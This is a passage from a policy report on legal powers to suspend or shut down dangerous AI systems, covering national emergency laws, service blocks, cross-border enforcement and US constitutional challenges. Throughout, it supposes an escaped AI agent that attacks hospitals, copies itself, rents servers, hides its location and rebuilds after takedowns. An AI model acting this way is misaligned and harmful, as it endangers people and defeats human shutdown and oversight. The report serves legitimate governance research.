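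This trigger is much easier to meet than the one for the US power over wire communications, which requires a war or the threat of one. An AI system attacking hospitals would threaten public safety whether or not a person was directing it. But section 132 covers only companies that provide communications networks, services or associated facilities. A minister could use it against the carriers that connect a data centre, but probably not against an AI developer or most of a cloud company's business. Ofcom could tell carriers to stop serving only one building, but officials would still have to find every carrier that connects it.

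India suspends networks far more often, and its rules are more detailed. Under the Government of India's *Telecommunications (Temporary Suspension Of Services) Rules, 2024*, the home secretary, who is the top civil servant in the national or a state home ministry, makes the order. If that is not feasible, a less senior official can act, but the order lapses unless the home secretary confirms it within 24 hours. The official must first consider whether any other reasonable means would work. The order must specify the area and type of service, and it can last at most 15 days. The government must publish the order and its reasons. A senior police officer sends it to a contact person each telecoms company must appoint.

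A review committee must meet within five days and can cancel the order. Its members are all senior civil servants, although a state's home secretary cannot sit on the committee that reviews that state's orders.

### What shutdowns have done

Governments often order internet shutdowns. Access Now's *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) documents at least 313 in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 the year before. Myanmar had 95 and India 65. Internet Society Pulse's *Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019—2025*, which uses its own method, recorded 916 over seven years, nearly half of them in India. About 71 percent lasted a day or less, so many Indian shutdowns have probably ended before the review committee has to meet.

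Few of these shutdowns had much to do with dangerous technology. Rosson and Anthonio linked 125 of the 2025 shutdowns to armed conflict and 64 to protests. Officials publicly acknowledged only about a third of the protest-related shutdowns. Governments also cut off satellite internet 14 times, up from four in 2024, so a satellite link is no longer a reliable way around a shutdown.

Rosson and Anthonio also found that 70 shutdowns coincided with grave human rights abuses, such as killings or torture by security forces. They counted abuses that happened in the same area and period as a shutdown, so the figure does not prove that the shutdowns caused the abuses, which soldiers may have planned anyway. But some shutdowns do harm people directly. In January 2025 Myanmar's military cut phone and internet service in the township of Tamu while bombing nearby towns, so residents could not get news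 or warn one another. An aid worker there said people now run for shelter whenever their phones lose signal. The Internet Society's *Shutdown Trends 2019–2025* (2026) also warns that shutdowns can endanger health and safety.

A regional shutdown would be a poor response to most AI emergencies. It might cut an AI agent off from its victims in the region, but it would also disconnect the hospitals officials were trying to protect and the engineers trying to repair them.

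### Blocking one service

India's government can also block a single website or app. Section 69A of the Information Technology Act, as WILMap's *Regulatory Entity* quotes it, applies when officials consider a block "necessary or expedient" on grounds including national security, relations with other countries and public order. Under the Government of India's *Procedure and Safeguards for Blocking for Access of Information by Public* (2009), the host normally gets at least 48 hours' notice of a hearing before a committee of officials. The process may take up to seven working days.

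In an emergency, the top civil servant in the information technology department can order the block without first hearing from anyone. The committee must consider the block within 48 hours, but it only makes a recommendation. The same civil servant then decides whether to keep the block. A second committee can cancel blocks but has to meet only once every two months. Companies must acknowledge an order within two hours, and disobeying one can lead to seven years in prison.

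On 16 June 2026 India blocked the messaging app Telegram for six days, in a dispute connected with the re-run of a national medical entrance exam. According to *No Safe Harbour* (Narayan, 2026), about 150 million people lost access. Telegram challenged the block, and the Delhi High Court ruled for the government on the fourth day. Section 69A mentions only "information", but the judge held that this word can include an entire app (Jha, 2026, *Social media platforms can be blocked in entirety under Section 69A*).

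Singh (2026), in *From Post To Platform*, finds this reading of the statute defensible but objects that the judgment does not explain when blocking a whole platform would go too far. The criticism seems fair, given how many ordinary users lost their messages because of an exam. The 2009 rules also keep requests and blocks confidential. Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026) reports that a High Court held in October that the government must notify affected users.

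The Telegram ruling would make it easier to block a dangerous chatbot, because a chatbot is software that people reach through an app or website. It would help less with an AI agent that has no users. Section 69A lets the government block public access, but an agent can break into computers even if the public can't access it.

The UK leaves similar decisions to judges. Under the *Online Safety Act 2023*, Ofcom can ask a court to make payment companies, search engines and advertising networks stop supporting a service that keeps breaking the Act. If that would not prevent significant harm, the court can order internet providers and app stores to restrict access to it. The court can act without notifying the service, and can issue interim orders when the risk is too serious to wait for a full investigation.

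These powers have not been quick to use. On 13 May 2026, Ofcom announced that it was preparing to go to court over a suicide forum it had already fined £950,000 (Linklaters, *The UK's Online Safety Act heats up*, 2026). The forum then blocked most UK visitors. In July, Ofcom said it could take no further legal action, although people could still reach the forum through a virtual private network (Bennett, *Ofcom says no further legal action after forum geoblock*, 2026).

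In October, Ofcom's head of online safety, Griffiths, told a parliamentary committee in *Online Safety Act* (2026) that Ofcom can apply to a court only while a service is still breaking its duties, and that even an interim order needs nearly as much evidence as a full one. Griffiths suggested that Parliament consider letting Ofcom itself give urgent temporary orders. Fines are a weak substitute. Ofcom had imposed 31, worth more than £7 million in total, but only two companies had paid, for a combined £135,000.

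### How Brazil got X to comply

Brazil's Supreme Court used blocking to make a foreign company obey its orders. Justice Alexandre de Moraes had ordered the social network X to suspend accounts that he said were spreading disinformation and threatening democracy. X refused, and on 17 August 2024 it announced that it was closing its Brazilian office. On 28 August the court posted an order on X giving the network's owner, Elon Musk, 24 hours to name a legal representative in Brazil.

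On 30 August, after the deadline passed, Moraes ordered a nationwide block of X, and the large internet providers began cutting off the site that night. X had more than 20 million users in Brazil. Moraes also set a fine of 50,000 reais a day, about $9,000, for anyone who used a virtual private network to reach the site. On 2 September a panel of five judges, including Moraes, unanimously upheld the block.

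Moraes had also frozen the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, Musk's satellite internet company, to secure payment of X's fines. Starlink is a separate company with different shareholders, but Moraes treated it and X as one economic group. Starlink said at first that it would not block X until it got its money back. It gave in on 3 September, after the telecoms regulator warned that Starlink could lose its licence. Ten days later Moraes had about 18 million reais transferred from the two companies' accounts to the government.

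Many Brazilians could use X again on 18 September, after it began sending its traffic through Cloudflare. Internet providers could not easily block the new addresses without blocking other websites that used them. X said the change was inadvertent. Moraes threatened X with a fine of 5 million reais a day. Cloudflare helped separate X's traffic so that the providers could restore the block. X then appointed a representative, suspended the accounts and paid its fines. Moraes lifted the block on 8 October, 39 days after ordering it.

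X obeyed because it wanted its Brazilian users back. The site kept running outside Brazil, and the court never controlled its servers. Similar pressure could work on an AI developer with customers or money in the country. It would have no effect on an agent whose owner had died, and waiting 39 days would be far too long if a system was doing serious damage.

### Why a block does not stop a system

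Internet providers carry out a block by refusing to connect their customers to certain addresses. The service's own machines receive no instruction and keep serving everyone else. The Online Safety Act requires judges to limit their orders, where possible, to users in the UK.

If the main danger is what a chatbot tells people, a national block could prevent much of the harm in that country. Some people would get around the block, but a chatbot that encourages suicide would still reach fewer people. A block would work less well against an agent that attacks computers, because the agent makes the connections itself. Internet providers could block its known addresses, but it could rent a server inside the country and attack from there. It could also keep copying itself, earning money and attacking people elsewhere.

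Only someone who controls an AI system's machines or accounts can stop it, and a developer may have that control from abroad. NEPIC's guide points out that hosting a model in the UK would not prevent a foreign company from connecting to the data centre and shutting it down. A government that doesn't control the machines or accounts needs a legal power over someone who does, or the right to take over the machines itself.

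### Entering a company's systems

Australia has both of these powers in Part 3A of its Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018. The home affairs minister can use them if an incident is affecting critical infrastructure, or is likely to, and there is a material risk of serious harm to the country's stability, defence or security. The minister must also be satisfied that no existing regulatory system could deal with the incident effectively. Nobody has to prove a crime or name a culprit. A 2024 amendment extended these powers from cyberattacks to other serious incidents.

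The mildest step is a demand for information. The minister can also authorise the head of the department to order a company to do something or stop doing something, but only if the company is unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps itself. The order must be necessary, proportionate and technically feasible. Anyone who disobeys can go to prison for up to two years, unless they took all reasonable steps to comply. A company that obeys in good faith is protected from claims for damages.

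If an order to the company would not be effective, the minister can ask the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, to intervene. The minister can do this only for cyber security incidents, and only if the prime minister and defence minister both agree. The agency's staff can then delete programs, disconnect computers from a network or remove them from the building. They cannot take "offensive cyber action" against the people responsible for the incident.

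The process can be quick. The minister normally gives the company 24 hours to comment on a draft, but can skip this if the delay would defeat the purpose. Ministers can also give their approval orally, as long as somebody writes it down within 48 hours. An authorisation lasts at most 20 days, though the minister can issue another. Section 32 of the same Act contains an ordinary power to give security directions, but using it requires negotiating with the company and normally giving it at least 28 days to respond.

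Part 3A would suit an emergency in which an AI agent was attacking Australian hospitals from an Australian data centre. The minister could order the operator to shut down the machines, and the agency could do it if the operator failed to. No judge has to approve the order, so working through the long list of conditions might take only a few hours. But the agency can intervene only in computers that belong to infrastructure covered by the Act. If the agent was running in Singapore, the minister could help Australian hospitals disconnect themselves but could not send the agency to stop the attacker.

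### Emergency laws that could cover AI

The UK government could give itself a new power to suspend services during an emergency by making temporary laws under Part 2 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*. It can make these laws if an event threatens serious damage to people's welfare, the environment or national security. According to the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Explanatory Notes*, they may contain any provision the government considers appropriate for dealing with the emergency. They must be proportionate and compatible with human rights. They lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case.

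On paper, Part 2 of the UK's Civil Contingencies Act could cover an order to shut down an AI system or the building it runs in. But the Act mostly offers a way to make new rules quickly. Lawyers would have to draft them while the AI system was still running, and companies would receive orders they had never prepared for. The Act can therefore be consistent with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's conclusion that the UK government lacks the powers it would need in an AI crisis. No government has used Part 2, even during the COVID-19 pandemic.

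According to NEPIC's guide, UK export law could restrict AI technology leaving the country, much as the US letter to Anthropic did, but would not directly prevent a British company from using British technology in the UK. One MP has proposed a dedicated shutdown power.

China has broader emergency laws and has begun planning for AI incidents. Its Cybersecurity Law lets the State Council approve temporary limits on network communications in a particular area during a major incident. Under the Emergency Response Law, authorities dealing with events such as riots or terrorist attacks can control the electricity supply to buildings and equipment in an area. If they classified an AI attack as such an event, they would have clearer legal authority to cut a data centre's power than US officials have.

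China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). That September, a technical committee issued a non-binding emergency guide for companies that offer generative AI. The guide sorts incidents into ten types and four levels of severity, and recommends automated monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

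Zhang and colleagues, who first circulated their paper in November 2025, say that China's preparations for AI emergencies remain underdeveloped. Their paper is mostly about prevention. They propose that regulators make developers test for dangerous abilities and commit in advance to what they will do if a model has them. They also suggest that, in an emergency, developers could suspend both public and internal access to a dangerous model, and cloud companies could cut off the computing power that an escaped model needs to spread. Suspending internal access would go further than the US export letter or a withdrawal from the EU market, either of which can leave the model running.

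China acted quickly in a milder case. In early 2026 many Chinese companies and local governments adopted OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Regulators soon restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies, after the national cyber emergency team warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete important data. This was much easier than stopping a runaway agent, because the state was mostly telling its own organisations not to use OpenClaw.

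### Speed and accountability

The fastest powers let one person order a suspension before hearing from the provider. An AI emergency can justify this, because a hearing takes time and might alert the AI system. Ofcom, by contrast, has to convince a judge first, and it spent months on a single forum even though it already knew the forum's name and address.

The drawback is that the first review often comes from colleagues of whoever gave the order. In India, committees of civil servants review orders made by other civil servants. In Brazil, Moraes ordered the block, set the fines, sat on the panel that reviewed the case and decided when X had done enough to have the block lifted. In Australia, the intelligence watchdog must receive a copy of the minister's authorisation within 48 hours but cannot cancel it.

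A law that allows suspension on general grounds such as "public safety" is also easier to misuse. India used similarly general wording against an app during an exam dispute, and other governments have shut down networks to suppress protests. Limiting the law to AI systems that are causing serious physical harm or disrupting essential services would reduce that risk. Lawmakers still have good reason to choose general words, because they cannot predict exactly how an AI system might become dangerous, and a narrower law might miss an emergency that nobody had thought of.

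A better compromise may be to keep the trigger broad but limit how long an order lasts. Australia's 20-day limit helps, but an official can still do a lot of damage in that time. A legislature could require the government to publish its reasons and have a judge confirm or cancel the order within two days. This would not slow the first response, since the order would already be in force when the judge reviewed it.

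## What happens when the service runs in another country?

Australia's home affairs minister can have intelligence staff sent into a data centre in Sydney, but not into one in Singapore. International law gives states fairly wide freedom to make rules about harmful conduct abroad, but much less to enforce them there. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not use its power on another state's territory unless a treaty or some other rule allows it. Australia could therefore treat an attack on its hospitals as a crime wherever it came from, but its officers would need Singapore's consent to enter a data centre there.

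Governments disagree about whether police break this rule when they send a command from their own country to a computer abroad. The FBI avoided the question in the PlugX case by deleting the malware only from computers in the United States. An AI agent that hid its location would make the question hard to avoid, because investigators would not know whose consent to ask for.

### Giving the order at home

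A government can often get around the limit by giving its order to a company on its own territory. The Commerce Department sent its June 2026 letter to Anthropic in the United States, and customers in Britain lost access to Fable. Sanctions take effect abroad through companies in much the same way.

US investigators tested how far this goes in 2013, when they served a warrant on Microsoft for emails it stored in Dublin. Microsoft's staff could have retrieved the emails from the United States, but the company refused, and a federal appeals court sided with it in 2016. Two years later, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data they control, wherever they store it. This part of the Act covers only data, but a judge hearing a valid case against a US cloud company could similarly order it to close an account in Frankfurt, which staff in Seattle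 could probably do within minutes.

A company may also face contradictory orders. The EU's blocking statute, for example, forbids European companies to comply with certain US sanctions on Iran and Cuba. A country that wanted to keep a foreign AI service running could pass a similar law. An order also achieves little if the machine running the service belongs to, say, a Singaporean company that does no business in the country that issued it.

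US courts can reach unusually far abroad through domain names, because Verisign, which runs the .com registry, is in Virginia. In 2012 federal prosecutors in Maryland had Verisign redirect bodog.com, a gambling site registered through a Canadian company, without needing that company's cooperation. A Canadian registrar such as easyDNS can insist on an order from an Ontario court, but for a .com name a US judge can order Verisign to act instead. US courts cannot do this for .ru names, because a Russian organisation runs that registry.

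### A worldwide order from Canada

A court can also use a foreign company's local business to control what the company does worldwide. Equustek, a small British Columbia firm that makes networking devices for industrial equipment, accused its distributor Datalink of using its trade secrets to build a competing product. Datalink ignored several court orders, left the province and kept selling from an unknown location, mostly to buyers outside Canada.

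Equustek asked Google for help in September 2012. Google removed 345 of Datalink's pages from its Canadian search results, but Datalink moved the material to new pages. In June 2014 a judge ordered Google to remove Datalink's websites from its results worldwide.

In *Google Inc. v. Equustek Solutions Inc.* (Supreme Court of Canada, 2017), seven of the nine judges upheld the order against Google. Because Google did business in British Columbia, the province's courts had power over it and could control its conduct anywhere if the order would not work otherwise. The original judge had called Google "an innocent bystander", but the majority held that a court can bind someone outside the lawsuit whose service makes the harm possible. That goes further than US Rule 65, which may not reach an innocent outsider. The two dissenting judges agreed that the court had the power but thought it should not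 have used it, partly because the supposedly temporary order was in effect final.

Google then asked a federal court in California to block enforcement of the Canadian order in the United States. Equustek did not contest the case. The *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunctive Relief* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2017) ruled for Google under Section 230(c)(1) of the Communications Decency Act, which forbids treating an online service as the publisher of other people's material. The judge did not decide whether the Canadian order also violated free speech or the respect that courts in different countries owe one another.

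Google took the California ruling back to Canada and asked the court to end the worldwide order. The judge refused in *Equustek Solutions Inc. v. Jack* (Supreme Court of British Columbia, 2018). No American law required Google to show the links, so it could obey the Canadian order without breaking US law. The California ruling meant only that nobody could enforce the order in American courts, and Canadian courts could still act against Google in Canada.

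A Canadian judge could probably use the same reasoning to order an American cloud company with Canadian customers to stop an AI agent running in Oregon. The company would have a weaker Section 230 argument than Google, because the order would concern conduct more than published material. Delay would be a bigger problem, since the worldwide order came 21 months after Equustek first approached Google. Datalink also kept opening new websites, so the court had to extend its list nine times.

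### Asking another government for help

If no company at home controls the machine, officials need help from the country where it is running. Several treaties and laws provide ways to request it, but most are meant for obtaining evidence.

| Channel | Is it in force? | Speed | What it can provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual legal assistance treaties | Yes, between many countries | Often months | Data, searches and seizures |
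| CLOUD Act agreements | Yes, between the US and the UK, and the US and Australia | Orders go straight to the provider | Data only |
| EU e-Evidence Regulation | Applies from 18 August 2026 | Ten days, or eight hours in an emergency | Data and preservation of data |
| EU freezing orders | Since December 2020 | Up to four days in urgent cases | Freezing of property used in a crime |
| Budapest Convention on Cybercrime | Since 2004 | Contact points open at all hours | Preservation, data and seizures |
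| Its Second Additional Protocol | Not by early 2025 | Emergency requests at all hours | Data, and faster handling of other requests |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime | Almost certainly not yet | Contact points open at all hours | Preservation, data and seizures |

The traditional channel is mutual legal assistance, in which one country sends a request to another's central authority, usually the justice ministry, and local prosecutors then get whatever order their own law requires. They can ask a judge to let police seize a server, which can stop the service. But a review group appointed by President Obama found in 2013 that requests to the United States took about ten months on average. Prosecutors can speed up an urgent request, but many countries will help with a search or seizure only if the conduct is also a crime under their own law. This requirement is again a problem when an AI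 agent has no criminal behind it.

The CLOUD Act also lets the United States make agreements that spare foreign police this wait. British and Australian authorities can send orders for data about serious crimes directly to American providers, as long as they do not target Americans or people in the United States. British police could get the account records of an agent running on an American company's servers, but they could not use the agreement to make the company switch the agent off.

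Under the EU's e-Evidence Regulation, a judge in one member country can order a provider in another to produce data, and a prosecutor can order it to produce basic account details. The provider must respond within eight hours if there is an imminent threat to someone's life or safety, including from an attack on critical infrastructure. An AI agent disrupting hospitals would meet this condition, but one that was only stealing from banks probably would not. A preservation order requires the provider to keep the agent's records but does not stop the agent.

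Investigators could in principle use the Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001, to disable an AI agent on a foreign server. Members must give their investigators the power to remove or block access to data on a searched computer, and the treaty defines data to include programs. One member can ask another to use this power, but the request requires a criminal investigation and a country willing to help.

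The Convention's Second Additional Protocol, opened in 2022, would speed this up when there is a significant and imminent risk to life or safety. Members could get stored data through their contact points without a formal request, and would handle emergency requests for other help at any hour. But the protocol needs five ratifications to take effect. Serbia and Japan ratified it in 2023, and it was still short of five in early 2025. The UN convention would extend similar arrangements to countries outside the Budapest system, including Russia and China. It opened for signature in October 2025 and needs 40 ratifications, so it is very unlikely to be in force yet.

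EU freezing orders fit an urgent shutdown best. If property used in a crime is about to disappear, the country receiving the order has 48 hours to decide on it and another 48 to carry it out. Ireland does not take part, which is a serious gap because it has so many data centres.

In an emergency, a telephone call to police in the other country might work faster than any of these. If Dutch police learn that attacks on hospitals are coming from a server in Amsterdam, they can open their own case under Dutch law without waiting for a foreign request. The caller would need to know whom to contact and have evidence that a Dutch prosecutor would believe.

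### Operation Endgame

Police and prosecutors have worked across borders to take down hundreds of servers at once. Since May 2024 they have carried out Operation Endgame, a series of actions against malware, much of which ransomware gangs use to first get into a victim's network. Two EU agencies coordinate the work, Europol for police and Eurojust for prosecutors.

| Action | Countries | Servers taken down or disrupted | Domains |
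|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 7 | More than 100 | More than 2,000 |
| May 2025 | 7 | More than 300 | 650 |
| November 2025 | 10 | 1,025 | 20 |
| June 2026 | 8 | 326 | 142 |
| November 2026 | 9 | 235 | 257 |

The first action took about three years to prepare. Investigators had been working on it since they took down the Emotet malware in 2021, according to Eurojust's *Major operation to take down dangerous malware systems* (2024). Eurojust held five coordination meetings and helped national authorities prepare and carry out requests for mutual legal assistance. Authorities in Denmark, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and the United States then acted at the same time.

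Later actions followed at intervals of five to twelve months, presumably because the investigators already knew one another and had plenty of evidence from seized machines. In November 2025 Eurojust sent an expert to help with judicial requests while the action was under way, according to *Authorities continue to protect citizens from cybercriminals during major malware operation* (Eurojust, 2025).

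The June 2026 action also used private lawsuits. Microsoft got its Miami restraining order against the Amadey and StealC malware on 11 June, and police began their action against the same malware on 15 June. The Dutch police page *Operation Endgame* (Politie) lists Microsoft among the partners. *Operation Endgame continues* (Eurojust, 2026) dates Eurojust's support for the operation to 2022, so even the quick actions followed years of cooperation.

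The latest action, announced on 12 November 2026, targeted three kinds of malware, as Otto (2026) reports in *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*. It involved the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Poland, Bulgaria and Moldova. Police seized 120 servers linked to CastleRAT, which lets attackers control computers remotely, and cleaned up 681 websites that had been spreading another program, Gootloader.

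Cooperation can be much wider. INTERPOL's *45,000 malicious IP addresses taken down in international cyber operation* (2026) describes an operation that covered 72 countries and territories but ran for more than six months. In a smaller case, Eurojust passed judicial requests to Bulgaria, Germany, Hungary and Romania in advance, and authorities took down 24 servers in seven countries during a one-day action against a criminal proxy service.

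### What came back

Some of the malware that police targeted in May 2025 came back. Six months later, the security company Zscaler found a new version of DanaBot, which steals banking details, with new control servers (Paganini, 2025, *New Danabot Windows version appears in the threat landscape after May disruption*). Police had identified many suspects and obtained 20 international arrest warrants, but anyone still free could rent more machines.

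Bumblebee and Trickbot were also targets in both 2024 and 2025, and Eurojust's *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* (2025) describes the 2025 action as aimed partly at successors to the malware targeted in 2024. Police took down another 102 StealC servers in November 2026, less than five months after the June action, according to Operation Endgame's *6.4 million victim datasets secured in international operation against malware networks*. It is unclear how many of these servers were new and how many the police had missed.

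Some services return even faster. The LockBit ransomware resurfaced one week after a coordinated police operation, according to *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), a study of takedowns of websites that sell attacks designed to overwhelm other sites with traffic. The study also cites a hate and harassment forum that recovered within months after several technology companies tried to shut it down. But it found substantial drops in traffic to the seized attack-for-hire sites, and signs that people now see the business as riskier. A takedown can therefore be worthwhile even if it is not permanent.

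Fear of arrest would not deter an AI agent in the same way, and an agent might be able to rebuild its own infrastructure. Police would have to find nearly all of its copies before acting, as they tried to do in Operation Endgame, but they would not have three years to prepare. Their existing contacts would still help, because it is much easier to reach a prosecutor in The Hague at short notice after working together on five previous actions.

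### Ukraine's requests to ICANN and RIPE NCC

Since cooperation between governments is slow, a government might look for an organisation that could disconnect a system everywhere. Ukraine tried this on 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion. Its digital minister, Fedorov, wrote to ICANN, the California non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names (Fedorov, 2022). He asked ICANN to revoke the country domains .ru, .рф and .su, help cancel the security certificates of websites using them, and shut down the root servers in Moscow and St Petersburg. Root servers direct computers to the registry for each domain ending. Fedorov argued that these measures would help people avoid Russian propaganda.

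Within days, ICANN refused Ukraine's request to disconnect Russia's internet domains. It explained that global policy did not allow it to disconnect a country's domains on its own initiative, according to the reply quoted in internetnews.me's *ICANN Refuses Ukrainian Request to Pull Russian Internet Domains* (2022). ICANN mostly checks requests from authorised parties inside the country concerned. Other organisations issue the certificates and run most of the root servers. ICANN also warned that acting on one country's request against another would permanently damage trust in the system. Its chief executive wrote that it had "no sanction-levying authority", according to Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine's Big Ask*.

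Fedorov also asked RIPE NCC, the Amsterdam registry that records who holds internet addresses in Europe, the Middle East and parts of Central Asia, to withdraw the addresses of all its Russian members. RIPE NCC's board had already resolved that wars and political disputes should not affect people's means of communication, as Kaufmann (2022) announced in *RIPE NCC Executive Board Resolution on Provision of Critical Services*. On 10 March RIPE NCC (2022) refused, saying that it had no mandate to withdraw the addresses under its members' policies or Dutch law, and that using the registry for political ends would damage the internet far beyond Russia.

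RIPE NCC also gave two practical reasons, which matter more for an AI emergency. Network operators decide for themselves how to route traffic, so deleting an address from the registry would probably not disconnect anyone immediately. Deletion would also make it harder to identify where traffic comes from, and investigators would need the registry's records to find the host of a dangerous AI agent.

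The argument for neutrality is strong when one country asks to disconnect another during a war, because millions of ordinary people would lose service. It is weaker against a request to suspend a few addresses used by an AI agent that is harming people in many countries. Even then, ICANN and RIPE NCC would need a rule that allowed them to act, or an order from a court with power over them. US judges have been cautious about issuing such orders. In 2016 a federal appeals court refused to let victims of terrorism take control of Iran's .ir domain to collect unpaid judgments, because the transfer would have harmed others who relied on the domain name system.

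### Cutting a country's own links

A state that cannot stop a foreign system may still cut its own connections to it. The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency to which nearly every country belongs, expressly preserves this right.

Article 34 lets a member state stop private telegrams and cut off other private telecommunications that appear "dangerous to the security of the State" or contrary to its laws, public order or decency. The state must follow its national law. When it stops a telegram, it must tell the office that sent it, unless doing so would endanger national security. The article does not require notice for other communications.

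Article 35 is broader and allows a member to suspend its international telecommunication service entirely, or only for particular routes or kinds of traffic, whether outgoing, incoming or in transit. The member must immediately notify the other members through the ITU's Secretary-General. The article does not require an emergency, a crime or anyone's approval, and it sets no time limit.

The ITU's definition of telecommunication is wide enough to include internet traffic. But these articles protect a state's rights in relation to other states, and officials still need a power under national law, such as section 132 of the UK's Communications Act.

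If an AI agent in Singapore were attacking Australian hospitals, Australia could invoke Article 35 and suspend all traffic from Singapore. That would disrupt banks, airlines and families, and the agent might still reach the hospitals through Japan. Blocking the agent's known addresses under Article 34 would do far less damage and could give Singapore's police time to find the server.

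## On what grounds can a court stop or reverse a cutoff?

A government that cuts only its own country's connections may still have to defend the decision in court, because local companies and residents lose service too. In the United States, opponents of a government cutoff have five main arguments: that it violates free speech, that officials illegally pressured a private company, that those affected got no proper hearing, that the government took property without paying for it, and that no law allowed officials to act. The first four rest on the Constitution, which binds governments but not companies. A customer whose provider cuts off service on its own initiative can usually rely only on the contract.

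### Free speech

US courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are orders that forbid speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court overturned an order shutting down a newspaper. In 1971 it refused to stop two newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Stewart wrote that the government had to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In 1979 a judge in Wisconsin did stop a magazine from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

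Shutting down an AI system is a prior restraint only if the system or its output counts as speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect a model's weights, because nobody uses those numbers to express an idea to another person. They think the Amendment probably does protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, and text that a person produces with a model. They doubt that courts would give a model speech rights of its own.

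Mark and Scher treat limits on access to a model as a licensing scheme. Courts accept licensing of speech if officials apply clear standards, decide promptly, have to justify a refusal and face review by a judge. A rule unrelated to content doesn't need all these safeguards.

The opposing view is that banning a model's weights also bans its speech, because a model exists to produce language. Users may have a right to receive that language even if the model has no right to speak. Mark and Scher cite the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, who points out that the Supreme Court has protected Americans' access to foreign propaganda. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech, but let the company rely on its users' rights.

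Mark and Scher's argument about weights also relies partly on a weak precedent. They compare weights to object code, which they say an appeals court left unprotected in a 1999 encryption case. The court later withdrew that ruling to rehear the case and never issued a new one.

In an emergency, the government's reason for acting may matter more than the legal status of model weights. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close an adult bookshop because people were using it for prostitution. The shop sold protected books, but the closure had nothing to do with them. Officials could make the same argument for stopping an AI agent that was breaking into hospital computer systems. The argument would be less convincing for a popular chatbot, particularly if officials had also complained about its answers.

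In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), all nine Supreme Court justices voted to uphold a 2024 law that barred app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok, which had 170 million American users, unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court assumed that free-speech rules applied but used a moderately demanding test, because the government's concern about China collecting Americans' data was unrelated to what people posted.

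The 2024 TikTok law avoided the main weakness of the 2020 orders against the app because Congress wrote the ban. It also gave the owner 270 days to sell and the courts time to rule before the ban began. An emergency order against an AI developer could have an equally good reason, but it would probably have neither a specific act of Congress behind it nor that much lead time.

### Pressure on a provider

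Officials may criticise speech and try to persuade companies to act against it, but the First Amendment bars them from coercing a company into suppressing or punishing someone else's speech. After a school shooting in 2018, New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, urged banks and insurers to reconsider their ties with the National Rifle Association. The association said Vullo had also privately offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the alleged conduct, if true, would violate the First Amendment.

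An appeals court had applied the same principle to payments in 2015. An Illinois sheriff wrote to Visa and Mastercard about Backpage, a site that carried sex advertisements, and both companies stopped serving it within days. The court did not order the sheriff to stop the threats until five months later.

These cases should not stop an official in an AI emergency from phoning a cloud company, telling it that one of its accounts is attacking hospitals, and asking it to look. The official can probably also mention any genuine legal duty the company has to act. The legal risk is much greater if the official threatens an unrelated investigation, or if the real complaint is about what a model or its developer has said.

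### Hearings and compensation

The Fifth Amendment normally requires notice and a chance to respond before the government takes away someone's property or legal rights. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how much another procedure would reduce that risk, and the government's interest, including the cost of that procedure.

Urgency can justify acting before the owner gets a hearing, but the owner still has a right to one afterwards. In *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing* (1974), the Supreme Court let officials seize a yacht without warning, partly because its user could have sailed it away. An AI agent that could copy itself elsewhere presents a similar problem. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), an appeals court held that a Chinese-owned company should have been shown the unclassified evidence behind an order to sell its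 wind farms near a US Navy site, and given a chance to respond.

The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property for public use, but this is a weak argument against a shutdown. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), the owners of gold mines that the government closed during the Second World War received no compensation, because officials had not taken over the mines or used them. Even a successful claim normally leads to payment later, not to restored service.

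### Lack of legal authority

Challengers have succeeded by arguing that an official exceeded the powers granted by a particular law. TikTok won this way in 2020, and so did the Tornado Cash users and the importers who fought the tariffs. Judges can cancel many unlawful decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on federal agencies. Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most of that Act, which would have made it harder for Legion LegalTech to overturn the June 2026 order.

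### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Several of these arguments arose in a 2026 dispute over Anthropic's contracts with the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. The contracts barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted permission for all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused.

On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which lets his department exclude a company from supplying certain systems.

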